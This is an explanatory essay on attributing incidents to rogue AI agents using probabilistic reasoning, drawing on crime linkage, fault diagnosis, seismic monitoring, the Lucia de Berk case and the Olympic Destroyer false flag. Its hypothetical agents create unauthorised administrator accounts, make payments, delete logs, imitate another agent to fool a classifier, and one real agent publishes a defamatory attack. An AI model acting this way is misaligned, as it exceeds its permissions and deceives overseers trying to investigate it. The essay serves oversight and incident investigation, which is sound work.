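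Porter (2014), in *A Statistical Approach to Crime Linkage*, calculates a ratio of this kind for each pair of crimes and then combines the ratios to form groups, merging the most similar crimes first. The merging needs care because E3 might resemble both E1 and E2 and bring them into one group, even though E1 and E2 are unlike each other.

These methods work fairly well on human offenders. *Using offender crime scene behavior to link stranger sexual assaults* compares five of them by AUC, the chance that a method scores a pair of crimes by the same offender higher than a pair by different offenders. The five methods reached between 0.86 and 0.91, where guessing would give 0.5. Allowing for some offenders being more consistent than others seemed to help.

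Even a method with an AUC of about 0.9 produces many false links when there are many incidents. Suppose a large company has 100 unexplained incidents, of which one agent caused five and the other 95 are unconnected to those five or to each other. The 100 incidents form 4,950 pairs, and only 10 of those are linked. The method might flag 70% of the linked pairs and 10% of the rest, giving 7 correct links and 494 false ones.

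Links also make evidence about one incident relevant to another. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that C sent the request for more capacity, and is 90% sure that whoever sent it also made the payment. It then finds proof that C could not have made the payment. C can now have sent the request only if the two incidents had different authors, which was unlikely, so the probability that C sent it falls from 50% to less than 10%. Investigators would miss this if they responded to the proof by dropping the link and suspecting C of the request as much as before.

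More things are uncertain when there are several offenders. *Evaluating evidence in linked crimes with multiple offenders* (2017) asks whether investigators can tell the offenders apart without knowing who they are, know that certain traces came from the same person, and know how many offenders there were. The company can't yet answer yes to any of these questions.

### Why rare similarities count for more

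The payment and the request went to the same cloud provider. The more popular the provider is, the less this suggests that one agent made both.

*Similarities as Evidence for Common Ancestry* (Sober and Steel, 2015) analyses the same question for species that share a trait. If any common ancestor would have been very recent, the likelihood ratio for common against separate ancestry is about 1/p, where p is the probability that a species has the trait. So the match favours a single agent by a factor of 2 if half of all agents that rent computing power would choose this provider, and by a factor of 50 if only one in fifty would. Both figures assume that an agent always returns to the provider it used before.

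A more general formula lets the trait change over time:

likelihood ratio = 1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−2rt)

Here t is the time since the common ancestor and r is the rate of change. If p is 1/50, the ratio starts at 50, falls to 19 when 2rt reaches 1, and approaches 1 as 2rt grows. An agent's habits can also drift as its memory fills up or somebody edits its instructions, so a match between incidents months apart is weaker evidence that one agent caused both than a match between incidents on the same night.

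Darwin thought that useful traits were almost worthless as evidence of ancestry. Whales and fish, for example, have similar bodies because that shape is good for swimming. Deleted log entries in two incidents are similarly weak evidence of a single agent, because any agent that wanted to hide would have a reason to delete them. Sober and Steel find that Darwin was right about traits that selection is spreading, and that a shared trait which selection works against is better evidence than a neutral one. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelt account name in two incidents, should therefore interest an investigator more than a shared clever technique.

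But some useful traits are excellent evidence. Nearly all living things use the same genetic code, and biologists take this as strong support for common ancestry. In Sober and Steel's model, selection that holds a trait in place slows change, which increases the likelihood ratio in favor of common ancestry. An agent would leave similar evidence if it had to keep to an odd file-naming scheme so that its own tools could find the files.

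A similarity can even favour separate sources. In one of their examples, a trait has three forms, and two species both have the second. One lineage can reach it only from the first form, and the other only from the third. An ancestor rarely has the second form, so the chance that both species end up with it is only about 0.02 if they share an ancestor, compared with 0.26 if they have separate ones. The company's account and payment follow the same pattern, because the agent best placed to cause one was badly placed to cause the other.

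These ratios are valid only if different agents choose independently, which is doubtful for agents that share a model. If one agent would return to the same provider 90% of the time, and unrelated agents would match one time in fifty, the ratio is 45. If two copies of a model would pick the same provider half the time because they share preferences, the ratio for "one agent" against "two copies" is only 1.8. The match is still good evidence that a single *model* was involved.

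### Common causes

Copies of a model may also go rogue for the same reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held more generally that if two events occur together more often than chance predicts, and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. Once we take that cause into account, the correlation disappears. In Reichenbach's terms, the cause *screens off* one event from the other.

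His example is a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat together. In the encyclopedia's version, their food is tainted on 10% of nights. On those nights each falls ill with probability 0.8, and on other nights with probability 0.1. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent.

If both are ill tonight, there is an 88% chance that the food was tainted and a 12% chance that they fell ill separately. The encyclopedia concludes that a correlation over many nights is evidence that a common cause exists, but doesn't establish that it operated on any particular night. An investigator with four incidents has the equivalent of one night. Even if rogue agents usually share a flawed model, two rogue agents at this company may have gone rogue for separate reasons.

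Two things can also be correlated without a common cause if both happen to be rising over time. Elliott Sober pointed out that sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen for centuries. If a company keeps adding servers while its finance team issues more payment cards, unexplained accounts and unexplained payments may both become more frequent, even if no single agent is responsible for both.

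A flaw in a shared model would be a simple common cause of the company's agents going rogue. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the model behind A and B has such a flaw. If it does, each agent independently has a 50% chance of going rogue, and if it doesn't, neither will. Each agent then has a 1% chance of going rogue overall. But if A has gone rogue, the model must have the flaw, so B's chance rises to 50%.

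### Sets of culprits

Before applying these figures, the company needs a list of the sets of agents that could be responsible. Reiter's theory of diagnosis, used earlier to rule out B, can produce one. It starts from *conflicts*. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be working normally, given what is known about the system. A conflict is minimal if it contains no smaller conflict. A *hitting set* includes at least one member of every conflict, and Reiter's minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts.

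de Kleer and Williams (1987) illustrate this with a circuit of three multipliers and two adders. Each multiplier should produce 6. The first adder takes the results of the first and middle multipliers, and the second adder takes those of the middle and last. Both outputs should be 12, but the first is 10.

- If the first adder, the first multiplier and the middle multiplier all worked, the first output would be 12. So at least one of these three is faulty.
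- The second output is 12, as it should be. If the second adder and the last multiplier work, the middle multiplier must have produced 6. If the first multiplier and first adder also worked, the first output would be 12. So at least one of these four is faulty.

The first adder and the first multiplier each belong to both conflicts, so either could be the only faulty part. The other minimal hitting sets pair the middle multiplier with either the second adder or the last multiplier. In those cases, two errors would have to cancel out in the second output.

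De Kleer and Williams then rank the sets by probability. If each part fails independently one time in a hundred, any single fault is initially 99 times as probable as any pair of faults. They therefore treat the first adder and the first multiplier as the main suspects.

To use this method on its four incidents, the company needs a likelihood cutoff for deciding what an agent could have done. Suppose it ignores likelihoods below 0.05 and assumes no outsider was involved.

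- E1, the administrator account, requires A or C to be rogue.
- E2, the payment, requires B or C to be rogue.
- E3 and E4 require at least one of the three.

The minimal hitting sets are C alone and the pair {A, B}. If the company later found a fifth incident that only B could have caused, C alone would no longer account for every incident, and the minimal sets would be {A, B} and {B, C}.

Which sets are minimal depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.01, A alone would also be a minimal set, because its likelihood of making the payment is 0.02. The method also leaves out {B, C} because C can account for every incident without B, but B may still have caused some of them.

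### C alone against A and B together

If A and B were both rogue, the company doesn't know which of them caused which incident. Suppose each incident is equally likely to be the work of either. The likelihood of each incident is then the average of A's and B's:

0.1505 × 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00126

For C alone, the product is 0.0012. The incidents therefore hardly distinguish between the two explanations, and the priors decide.

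If each agent independently has a 1% chance of going rogue, then before considering the evidence, it is 99 times as probable that only C went rogue as that only A and B did. The evidence is slightly more likely if A and B were responsible, which lowers the odds in favour of C alone to about 94 to 1.

If A and B both run the model described above, B has a 50% chance of going rogue given that A has, which makes the prior for both going rogue 50 times higher. The margin in favour of C alone then falls to about 2 to 1, even though the company has learned nothing new about the incidents.

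The table gives the probabilities of all seven possible sets, leaving out the catch-all. In the last column, all three agents share a model with the same 2% chance of a flaw.

| Rogue agents | Likelihood of the incidents | All independent | A and B share a model | All three share a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00012 | 9% | 3% | 2% |
| B | 0.000024 | 2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| C | 0.0012 | 87% | 62% | 20% |
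| A and B | 0.00126 | 0.9% | 33% | 21% |
| A and C | 0.0006 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 10% |
| B and C | 0.00151 | 1.1% | 0.4% | 25% |
| A, B and C | 0.00135 | 0.01% | 0.4% | 22% |

People usually prefer the explanation with the fewest culprits. This is right when agents go rogue rarely and independently, because each additional culprit requires another improbable event. But if the agents share a model, a single improbable flaw can make several of them go rogue. If a flaw gives each of three agents an independent 50% chance of going rogue, all seven possible sets of culprits have the same prior probability, so parsimony is no reason to prefer one culprit over three. If the chance is 80%, the prior for all three is 16 times the prior for C alone.

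Before accusing a single agent, the company should find out which of its agents run the same model. Shutting down only C would leave a 13% chance that a rogue agent was still running if the agents were independent, 38% if A and B shared a model, and 80% if all three did.

The company would need evidence for the 50% figure, which it could get by rerunning A and B in the same situations and counting how often both go rogue. Sharing a model doesn't guarantee a high figure, because the two agents have different instructions and tools. For example, a flaw that appears only when an agent is handling money might never affect a coding agent. Other shared causes, such as a flawed harness or a malicious document both agents have read, would affect the priors in the same way as a flaw in the model.

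### Who did which part

The likelihood of 0.00126 depends on the assumption that A and B were equally likely to have caused each incident. It is tempting to look at the incidents first and then assign each one to whichever agent explains it best. With A creating the account and B doing the rest, the product is:

0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.0072

This is six times the likelihood for C alone, and if A and B share a model, it would make the pair about three times as probable as C. But it is calculated for only the division of labour that fits best. The company could justify that only if it had reason to think that two rogue agents would have planned the work together and divided it by ability. Otherwise, it has to count the divisions that fit less well too, including those where A makes the payment.

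To tell whether one agent or two caused the incidents, an investigator should look for links between incidents that the most likely two-agent explanation assigns to different agents. Suppose the company proves that the agent that made the payment also sent the request. That rules out some divisions of labour between A and B, but not the most likely one, in which B did both and A created the account. With A and B sharing a model, the odds in favour of C alone, which were 2 to 1, rise only to about 2.6 to 1. If the company instead proves that the agent that made the payment also created the account, that rules out the most likely division, and the odds rise to about 37 to 1.

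### When nobody knows how many sources there are

An investigator has only seven sets of agents to compare when there are three agents, but more than a million when there are 20. The number of ways to group incidents by author also grows quickly, from 15 for four incidents to 115,975 for ten. If unknown agents may also be involved, the investigator can't list the candidates.

Seismologists deal with a similar problem. A network of about 120 seismic stations monitors the world for nuclear explosions. Each station records ground vibrations called *arrivals*, and software has to work out how many earthquakes or explosions there were and which arrivals came from each. As much as 90% of what a station detects may be false. When Arora, Russell and Sudderth described their system in *NET-VISA* in 2013, the software then in use missed nearly a third of the events in the relevant size range, and about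 half of the events it reported were spurious.

NET-VISA is a Bayesian system that replaces the part of the software that groups arrivals into events. Arora's *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* classifies it as an *open universe* model, meaning one that doesn't fix in advance which objects exist. Its prior on the number of events averages 4.6 per hour. Its prior on their location gives more probability to places with past earthquakes, but spreads a thousandth of the probability evenly over the Earth so that an explosion anywhere remains possible, much in line with Cromwell's rule.

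The rest of the model gives the probability of what each station would record. It includes the chance that a station detects an event of a given size and distance, the rate of false arrivals, and the echo-like arrivals that follow a real signal and might otherwise be mistaken for further events. Unlike the older methods, the model also counts a station's failure to detect an event it should have picked up as evidence against that event.

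NET-VISA then searches for the most probable set of events:

1. It starts by treating every arrival as noise or as an echo of the arrival before it.
2. It proposes new events by working back from an arrival to where and when its source could have been.
3. It reassigns arrivals among the events and adjusts each event's time, place and size.
4. It gives each event a score, the probability of the whole explanation with the event divided by its probability without it. It deletes any event with a score below 1.

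The company could score a suspected second culprit the same way. Suppose it starts with A alone and considers adding B, and the incidents are 10.5 times as probable if both are rogue as if only A is. If the agents are independent, the prior for the pair is 1/99 of the prior for A alone, so B's score is about 0.1 and the company drops B. If A and B share the flawed model, the two priors are equal, so B's score is 10.5 and the company keeps B.

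Arora and colleagues tested NET-VISA on a week of data containing 832 events that human analysts had confirmed. It found 88.5% of them, compared with 69.7% for the existing software, so it missed about 60% fewer events, without adding false detections. Its advantage was largest for events with the least evidence. Among events with most of the detecting stations on one side, it found 77% and the existing software found 49%.

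Some of NET-VISA's apparent false alarms were probably real events that the analysts had missed. A more detailed catalogue for the continental United States listed 132 events that week. The analysts had found 3% of these and NET-VISA 14%, both using the same network. The international data centre that runs the system got broadly similar results in its own evaluation. During the aftershocks of Japan's 2011 Tohoku earthquake, 98.4% of the events NET-VISA reported matched one in the centre's reviewed list.

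These results are good evidence that an investigator can estimate the number of sources along with everything else, without settling it first. However, NET-VISA learned its probabilities from 2.5 months of recordings with thousands of confirmed events, and no company has a comparable record of its rogue agents. An agent's behavior can also change with each new version, while the physics of seismic waves stays the same.

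NET-VISA also assumes that events occur independently. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for aftershocks, since one earthquake makes others nearby more likely. Agents that share a model or pass each other passwords are likely to go rogue in clusters too. NET-VISA also reports only the most probable explanation. In the company's case where A and B share a model, it would report "C alone" and omit the pair's 33% probability.

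### What to count

The number of culprits depends on whether the investigator counts models, deployments or instances. If agents A and B share a flawed model and both go rogue, that is one model, two deployments and possibly dozens of instances if A was running as 50 at the time. The numbers of models and instances also differed in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Whether an investigator treats C as one agent or several affects the priors. Suppose C runs as 100 instances, each with an independent 1% chance of going rogue. The chance that at least one goes rogue is 63%, and if at least one has, there is a 42% chance that more than one has. An investigator who gives C as a whole a 1% chance would put its chance of misbehaving far too low and would overlook the possibility of several rogue instances.

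Counting instances can mislead too. A harness may stop an instance and start a new one from a saved summary of its work. The new instance continues the old one's plan, so for most purposes the two are one agent. The same goes for an agent that starts ten helpers and tells each what to do. The first agent decided once to cause harm, and the helpers' actions are poor evidence of whether they would have done it unprompted.

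Groups of agents without a leader are harder to diagnose. Two agents may do similar harm because they share a flaw or because they are working together, and screening off can help tell these apart. Suppose reruns establish that the model behind A and B is flawed, and B goes rogue in half of them. If the flaw is their only connection, B should go rogue equally often whether or not A does. If B goes rogue in 90% of the runs where A does and in 10% of the others, something else connects them. They may be exchanging messages, or both may be reading the same file. The company can then cut off the messages or remove the file and run the two agents again.

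## Explanations missing from the list and evidence that misleads

C's posterior of 89% depends partly on the least certain numbers in the company's table, the four likelihoods of 0.05 for O, the catch-all. Nobody measured them. Suppose the right figure is 0.2, because something not on the list would produce incidents like these fairly readily:

- O's prior times its likelihoods: 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00016
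- Total for A, B, C and O: 0.00056

O's posterior rises from 0.2% to about 28%, and C's falls from 89% to about 64%. The company uses the same guess four times, so quadrupling it multiplies O's product by 256. If the guess were 0.25, O would be slightly more probable than C.

C stays ten times as probable as A whatever value the company enters for O. An investigator can therefore pick the most probable suspect on the list and still accuse an innocent agent.

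### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen argued that to believe the best explanation in a set, you must already believe that the truth is probably somewhere in the set. The company did believe this, since giving O a prior of 0.1 meant assuming a 90% chance that A, B or C was responsible. Comparing the three agents with one another can't show whether that assumption was reasonable. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997) adds that the problem would remain even if the best explanation were usually true, because people can choose only among the explanations they have come up with.

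Van Fraassen also argued, more boldly, that many theories nobody has formulated would explain the evidence as well as our favourite does, and that most of them must be false. Since we know nothing else that bears on whether our favourite is true, he concluded, we should treat it as a random pick from a mostly false class. This argument is much less convincing for a company's servers than for fundamental physics, because the company knows a good deal about who could reach the build server, and most imaginable culprits have very low prior probabilities.

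Schupbach (2013), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, replies that the objection blames a form of inference for bad input. A valid deduction can also lead to false conclusions from false premises, and nobody thinks this discredits deduction. He seems right about the logic, but his reply doesn't help the company, which needs to know whether its own list of explanations is any good.

Peter Lipton suggested avoiding the problem of an incomplete list by comparing a hypothesis with its own negation. The company would ask whether "C did it" explains the incidents better than "C did not do it". Dellsén responds in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* with the example of someone who comes home to a broken lock, overturned furniture and missing valuables. "Somebody broke in" explains all this, while "nobody broke in" explains none of it. The negation of almost any other explanation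 would also fail to explain the scene, so nearly every explanation would beat its negation.

Lipton had another version, in which we reject a hypothesis in favor of its negation once somebody finds a better rival. Dellsén imagines a detective who uses this version to check her prime suspect. If she finds a more plausible suspect, she can stop worrying about the first, but she has the same worry about the second.

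The catch-all has the same weakness in probability theory. The likelihood of "none of the above" is an average over every unlisted explanation, weighted by how probable each one is, and nobody can calculate it without knowing what those explanations are. In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015), the statistician George Barnard argued that probabilities add up to one only if somebody has listed every possible hypothesis, which he thought nobody can ever do. Likelihoods don't have to add up to anything. The company can therefore defend "10 to 1 for C against A", but not "89%", without knowing what else might have happened.

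Some philosophers accept van Fraassen's objection and add a condition, for example that the best explanation must also be good enough. "Good enough" is hard to define here because any detailed series of events is improbable. Even if C caused the four incidents, their probability is only one in 830. A more useful warning sign is an incident that no listed candidate was likely to have caused. Suppose a fifth incident had a likelihood of 0.001 under A, B and C, and 0.05 under O. With the company's original figures, O's posterior would rise from 0.2% to 7%, and a sixth incident like it would raise it to 79%.

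In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) proposes that people should infer the best explanation only once they have justified beliefs about all the easily available ones, which means fairly late in an inquiry. On this view, the company should look for other explanations before it names C.

### Explanations nobody has thought of

Even a careful search for explanations may miss the true one. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that this has happened routinely in the history of science. Scientists repeatedly accepted a theory after rejecting every rival they could think of, and later scientists preferred one that their predecessors had never considered. Pierre Duhem had raised a similar worry about light. Physicists had assumed that it must be either a stream of particles or a wave in some medium, and he asked why it could not be something else.

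The same thing has happened in criminal investigations. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes how a nurse came under suspicion for a series of deaths on a neonatal ward in Toronto. No one discovered until later that new latex products in the feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. On an English ward, a statistician worked out when deaths had begun to rise, and a doctor recognised the date as the one on which the hospital had changed its supplier of milk formula.

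In *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, Dellsén replies to Stanford that the risk of a missing rival explanation depends on who has been looking and for how long. Suppose there is a 28% chance that the true explanation is missing from the company's list, and that an outsider who studied the evidence would have a one in three chance of thinking of it. If four outsiders find no new explanation, the 28% falls to about 7%, provided they think independently. If they have the same training and would all miss the same things, it falls only to about 21%, so the company would do better to ask an accountant and a network engineer than four security analysts.

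Fitelson and Thomason (2008) warn in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* that it isn't always safe to ignore an unlisted explanation because it seems far-fetched. An explanation with a prior of only 0.001 that made all four incidents certain would have a product of 0.001, nearly three times C's, and a posterior of about 71%. However, an explanation usually predicts everything only because someone has filled in the details to fit, and each detail should lower its prior. For example, "an intruder did it" may have a prior of 0.02, but the prior of "an intruder who wanted exactly these four things did it" is much lower.

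### What belongs in the catch-all

The best way to improve a guess about O is to replace part of it with explanations that do make predictions. The company should consider at least these:

- A human intruder. Someone who had stolen an engineer's password would want an administrator account and would have good reason to delete log entries. People also pose as agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* notes that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of obviously human activity.
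- A hijacked agent. Somebody may have planted instructions in a web page or file that an agent read. If the agent was C, then C did carry out the actions and stopping it would help, but whoever planted the instructions could hijack another agent next.
- A malfunction. A clean-up script may have deleted the log entries too early, or a billing system may have repeated an old payment.
- An unlisted agent, such as a test copy that everyone has forgotten or an agent that belongs to a supplier.
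- Coincidence. The four incidents may have separate and innocent causes.

AI Investigations, an online guide to investigating AI incidents, warns that investigators rarely know at the start whether an agent acted on its own, was being used by someone or was under attack.

When the company adds one of these to the table, it should take the new candidate's prior out of O's and leave the other priors unchanged. Suppose it gives the human intruder 0.02 of O's 0.1 and estimates likelihoods of 0.5 for the administrator account, 0.2 for the payment, 0.6 for the deleted log entries and 0.1 for the request. The intruder's product is then 0.02 × 0.006 = 0.00012, a third of C's. The intruder's posterior would be about 23%, a hundred times the posterior the company had given all of O. Unlike the original guess, these figures give the company something to check, such as whether any engineer's account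 logged in from an unfamiliar place.

### Coincidence and the case of Lucia de Berk

Coincidence needs separate treatment because it casts doubt on whether there is a culprit. Green and colleagues point out that in most murder cases, somebody clearly committed a murder. When patients die on a hospital ward, investigators must also work out whether anyone killed them.

Lucia de Berk was a paediatric nurse in The Hague. After a child in her care died suddenly in 2001, her hospital searched its records for other suspicious deaths and resuscitations, and investigators did the same at another hospital where she had worked. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, give the figures that the court's expert used:

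| Ward | Shifts | De Berk's shifts | Incidents | Incidents on her shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliana Children's Hospital | 1,029 | 142 | 8 | 8 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 41 | 366 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Red Cross Hospital, ward 42 | 339 | 58 | 14 | 5 |

The expert, law psychologist Henk Elffers, assumed that incidents fell on shifts at random. For each ward, he calculated the probability that de Berk would be on duty for at least as many incidents as she was. He multiplied the result for the children's hospital by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have had such a record by chance. Then he multiplied the three results together and got 1 in 342 million.

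The last step was a mistake. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) show why in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, using the example of a nurse who has worked on 100 wards and has an ordinary record on each. On every ward, the probability of doing at least as badly by chance is about one half. Multiplying these probabilities gives less than one in a trillion trillion, although nothing unusual has happened. Elffers's method therefore makes a nurse look guiltier for having worked in more places.

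Other calculations gave very different answers:

- Combining the three wards into one set of data, but otherwise keeping Elffers's assumptions, gives about 1 in 3.8 million.
- Using the same combined data and letting some nurses have higher rates of incidents than others gives 1 in 49.
- Leaving out the children's hospital, where the suspicion began, and analysing the other two wards gives about 1 in 45.

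The multiplication was the most obvious error, but correcting it still leaves a tiny probability. The assumption that all nurses have the same incident rate mattered far more. Rates might differ for innocent reasons. For instance, a nurse decides when to call a doctor, and a call can turn an event into an "incident". But Gill and colleagues had no measurements of how much nurses differ, so they assumed that in two thirds of random pairs, one nurse has at least twice the other's rate. Their figure of 1 in 49 is therefore better evidence that the calculation was sensitive to its assumptions than it is of the true probability.

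None of these figures is the probability that de Berk was innocent, which the econometrician Aart de Vos tried to estimate with Bayes' rule. As Meester and colleagues report, he started with a prior of 1 in 100,000 that she was a murderer and used four likelihood ratios: 1/2 because she had never confessed, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 7,000 for the incidents on her shifts, and 5 for a diary entry about giving in to a "compulsion". This gave posterior odds of 8.75, or about a 90% probability of guilt. De Vos argued that this was too low to convict anyone, and Meester and colleagues thought his numbers could hardly be justified.

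A Dutch court sentenced de Berk to life imprisonment in 2003, and an appeal court convicted her in 2004 of seven murders and three attempted murders. A new trial acquitted her in 2010. De Vos had used the right formula but still calculated a 90% probability that an innocent woman was guilty, partly because the formula took the list of incidents as given.

### How suspicion selects the incidents

*Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) describes how people who already suspected de Berk put that list together. Several medical experts classified events as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because she had been there. The hospital left out other events because they weren't "unexplained". One incident was first counted against her, but when it turned out to have happened while she was on holiday, it was no longer classed as an incident.

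If people count an event as an incident partly because the suspect was present, the suspect will have been present at many incidents, which makes the evidence circular.

*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* uses an invented example to show how large the effect can be. A hospital hires an innocent nurse just as deaths rise, for unrelated reasons, from 100 to 200 a year. Unbiased experts would call 10% of deaths suspicious in both years, giving 10 before the nurse arrived and 20 afterwards. Experts who know about the suspicion call 5% of the earlier deaths and 15% of the later ones suspicious, giving 5 and 30. Their bias makes the risk appear six times as high after the nurse arrived, instead of twice as high, although nobody has lied or miscounted a death.

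The company could make the same mistake. Suppose the payment made its analysts suspect C, so they searched for anything involving cloud providers, found the request for more capacity and added it to the list as E4. If they would have ignored an equally odd message that pointed to A, they can't treat E4 as though it had turned up by itself. Without E4, C's posterior falls from 89% to 75%. As with searches of a suspect's logs, the remedy is to search equally hard for incidents that would implicate A, B or an outsider.

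The company doesn't have to discard the payment just because it started the suspicion. Meester and colleagues left out the data from the children's hospital because the method they were using requires investigators to choose the hypothesis before seeing the data. Bayes' rule doesn't require this, so the company can count the payment unless someone has already raised C's prior because of it.

The report's main remedy is *blinding*, which means keeping information from people whose judgement it could distort. A toxicologist can test a blood sample without knowing whether the suspected nurse was on duty. At the company, whoever decides whether an event counts as an incident should see what happened but not which agents were running.

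Blinding won't remove every pattern that has an innocent explanation. According to the report, most deaths at one hospital happened in the morning, when most nurses were on duty, so for most full-time nurses, more patients died while they were at work than while they were away. Similarly, an agent that runs all day will have been running during most incidents, whichever agent caused them.

### Planted evidence

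Sometimes an unknown culprit misleads investigators on purpose. In February 2018, malware known as Olympic Destroyer attacked computers at the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The security company Kaspersky found that its file-erasing component contained a hidden record identical to one in earlier malware from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. When Microsoft's software builds a program, it adds this record, called a *Rich header*, which lists the tools the programmer used. The exact match suggested that the two programs came from the same source.

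Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a set of programming tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that didn't exist when those tools came out, and its start-up code was a kind that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus malware. The researchers also found another version of the program, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the hotels, with a header that looked genuine. They think the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

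Kaspersky has given two accounts of how soon it became suspicious. In its technical report, it says the match felt too good to be true from the beginning. But in *The Olympic False Flag*, it says its researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, then reconsidered because the motive and other details didn't fit. Exposing the forgery weakened the case against Lazarus but didn't identify the attacker, and Kaspersky left that question open. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

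An investigator can allow for forgery by including it in the likelihood. If X might imitate Y, then:

P(trace | X) = P(X imitates Y) × P(trace | X imitates Y) + P(X does not) × P(trace | X does not)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Lazarus's programs had this header and that another group's program would have it by accident one time in a million. The header would favour Lazarus by 500,000 to 1. If there is also a 1% chance that another group would plant it, the ratio falls to about 50 to 1. However distinctive a signature is, the ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the probability that the other candidate would forge it successfully.

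If the mismatch between the header and the code would occur in nine forgeries out of ten but in only one genuine Lazarus program in 10,000, it favours a forger by 9,000 to 1. Together, the header and the mismatch favour another group over Lazarus by 180 to 1. But Lazarus could have faked its own header badly so that investigators would clear it. If one Lazarus program in 100 were such a double bluff, the ratio would fall to about 2 to 1. Investigators therefore need some idea of how devious each candidate is, and they will rarely have good evidence about that.

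In the company's case, the invented classifier attributed the request for more capacity to C, which favoured C over A by 4.7 to 1. If a rogue A had a 30% chance of copying C's style well enough to fool the classifier every time, the classifier would attribute 40.5% of A's messages to C instead of 15%, and the ratio would fall to 1.7 to 1. The company should check whether A had ever seen C's messages, since it could hardly have copied them otherwise.

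It is easier to forge one trace than to make all of them agree. An agent can sign a message with another agent's name, but it would also have to match that agent's timing, login records and usual mistakes. So investigators should compare traces from different sources, especially when the culprit may have been able to alter the logs, which was also a concern in the Hugging Face intrusion. Evidence that resembles too many suspects is another warning sign. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* notes that Olympic Destroyer shared code with several malware families, and that this could indicate an attempt to confuse researchers. Shared code can also be innocent, since some of the code Olympic Destroyer shared came from a publicly available hacking tool.

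### When there is no list of suspects

In the Matplotlib affair of February 2026, investigators started without a list of possible operators. The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on a harness that was easy to guess. The day after the attack on the maintainer, Willison (2026) noticed a row of crustacean emoji in the agent's profile and associated them with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. But anyone could download OpenClaw, so this hardly helped identify the operator.

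Suppose 100,000 people were running such agents. If one in ten of them fitted a clue about the operator's time zone, and one in twenty fitted an independent clue about the operator's interests, about 500 people would fit both. An investigator who ranked the three best-known suspects would probably have been ranking innocent people.

The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software by itself. He had run the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which helps explain why its activity didn't lead back to him. He apologised, and said he had neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it.

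His statement is better evidence that he ran the agent than that he didn't order the attack. Few people would want to take the blame for someone else's agent, although doing so anonymously carries little risk. But an operator who had ordered the attack would have at least as much reason to deny it as one who hadn't, so his denial barely changes the odds that he ordered it.

The AI Incident Database lists both the person who deployed the agent and the language model behind it as unknown. AI Investigations, last reviewed in June 2026, four months after the operator's statement, still classifies the case as "attribution blocked" and describes the agent's autonomy as contested.

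## Choosing the next test and deciding when to act

The company has two serious candidates left, C at 89% and A at 9%. It can look for new evidence, but most checks take time, and a rogue agent may still be running. The company therefore has to choose the check likely to be most informative and decide what to do about the agents in the meantime.

### How much a test would tell

De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, gave a rule for choosing the next measurement on a broken circuit, as part of their method for finding several faults at once. They measure the investigator's uncertainty by its *entropy*:

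H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each candidate, and the sum runs over all of them. Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 bit when there are two equally likely candidates. For each possible test, the investigator calculates the entropy each result would leave, then averages these figures, weighted by the probability of each result. The best test has the lowest average. The expected drop in entropy is the information the test should yield.

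In their circuit of three multipliers and two adders, the first adder and the first multiplier each have about a 48% probability of being faulty once both of the circuit's outputs are known. Measuring the first multiplier's output distinguishes between them, because it will be 4 if the multiplier is faulty and 6 if the adder is. Measuring the last multiplier's output would be almost useless, because both explanations predict that it works.

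The rule also implies that when a fault lies somewhere in a chain and every link is equally suspect, it is best to test the middle. If a log was intact on Monday and altered by Friday, the investigator should open Wednesday's backup first.

We can apply the rule to the company by leaving out B and O and rounding the other probabilities to 10% for A and 90% for C, which gives an entropy of 0.469 bits. Suppose the company leaves a marker file, a note about a fault in the build scripts, in the home folder of the new administrator account. The server records whether someone using that account opens the file, but not which agent did. If A is the culprit, it would open the file with probability 0.8, because it repairs code all day. If C is the culprit, the probability is 0.1.

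| Result | Probability | A | C | Entropy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File read | 0.17 | 47% | 53% | 0.998 bits |
| File not read | 0.83 | 2.4% | 97.6% | 0.164 bits |

The average entropy left after the test is 0.17 × 0.998 + 0.83 × 0.164 = 0.306 bits, so the test should yield about 0.16 bits, roughly a third of what the company would need to be certain. If somebody reads the file, the company will be less sure than it was before, but that is still useful to know if the company was about to accuse C.

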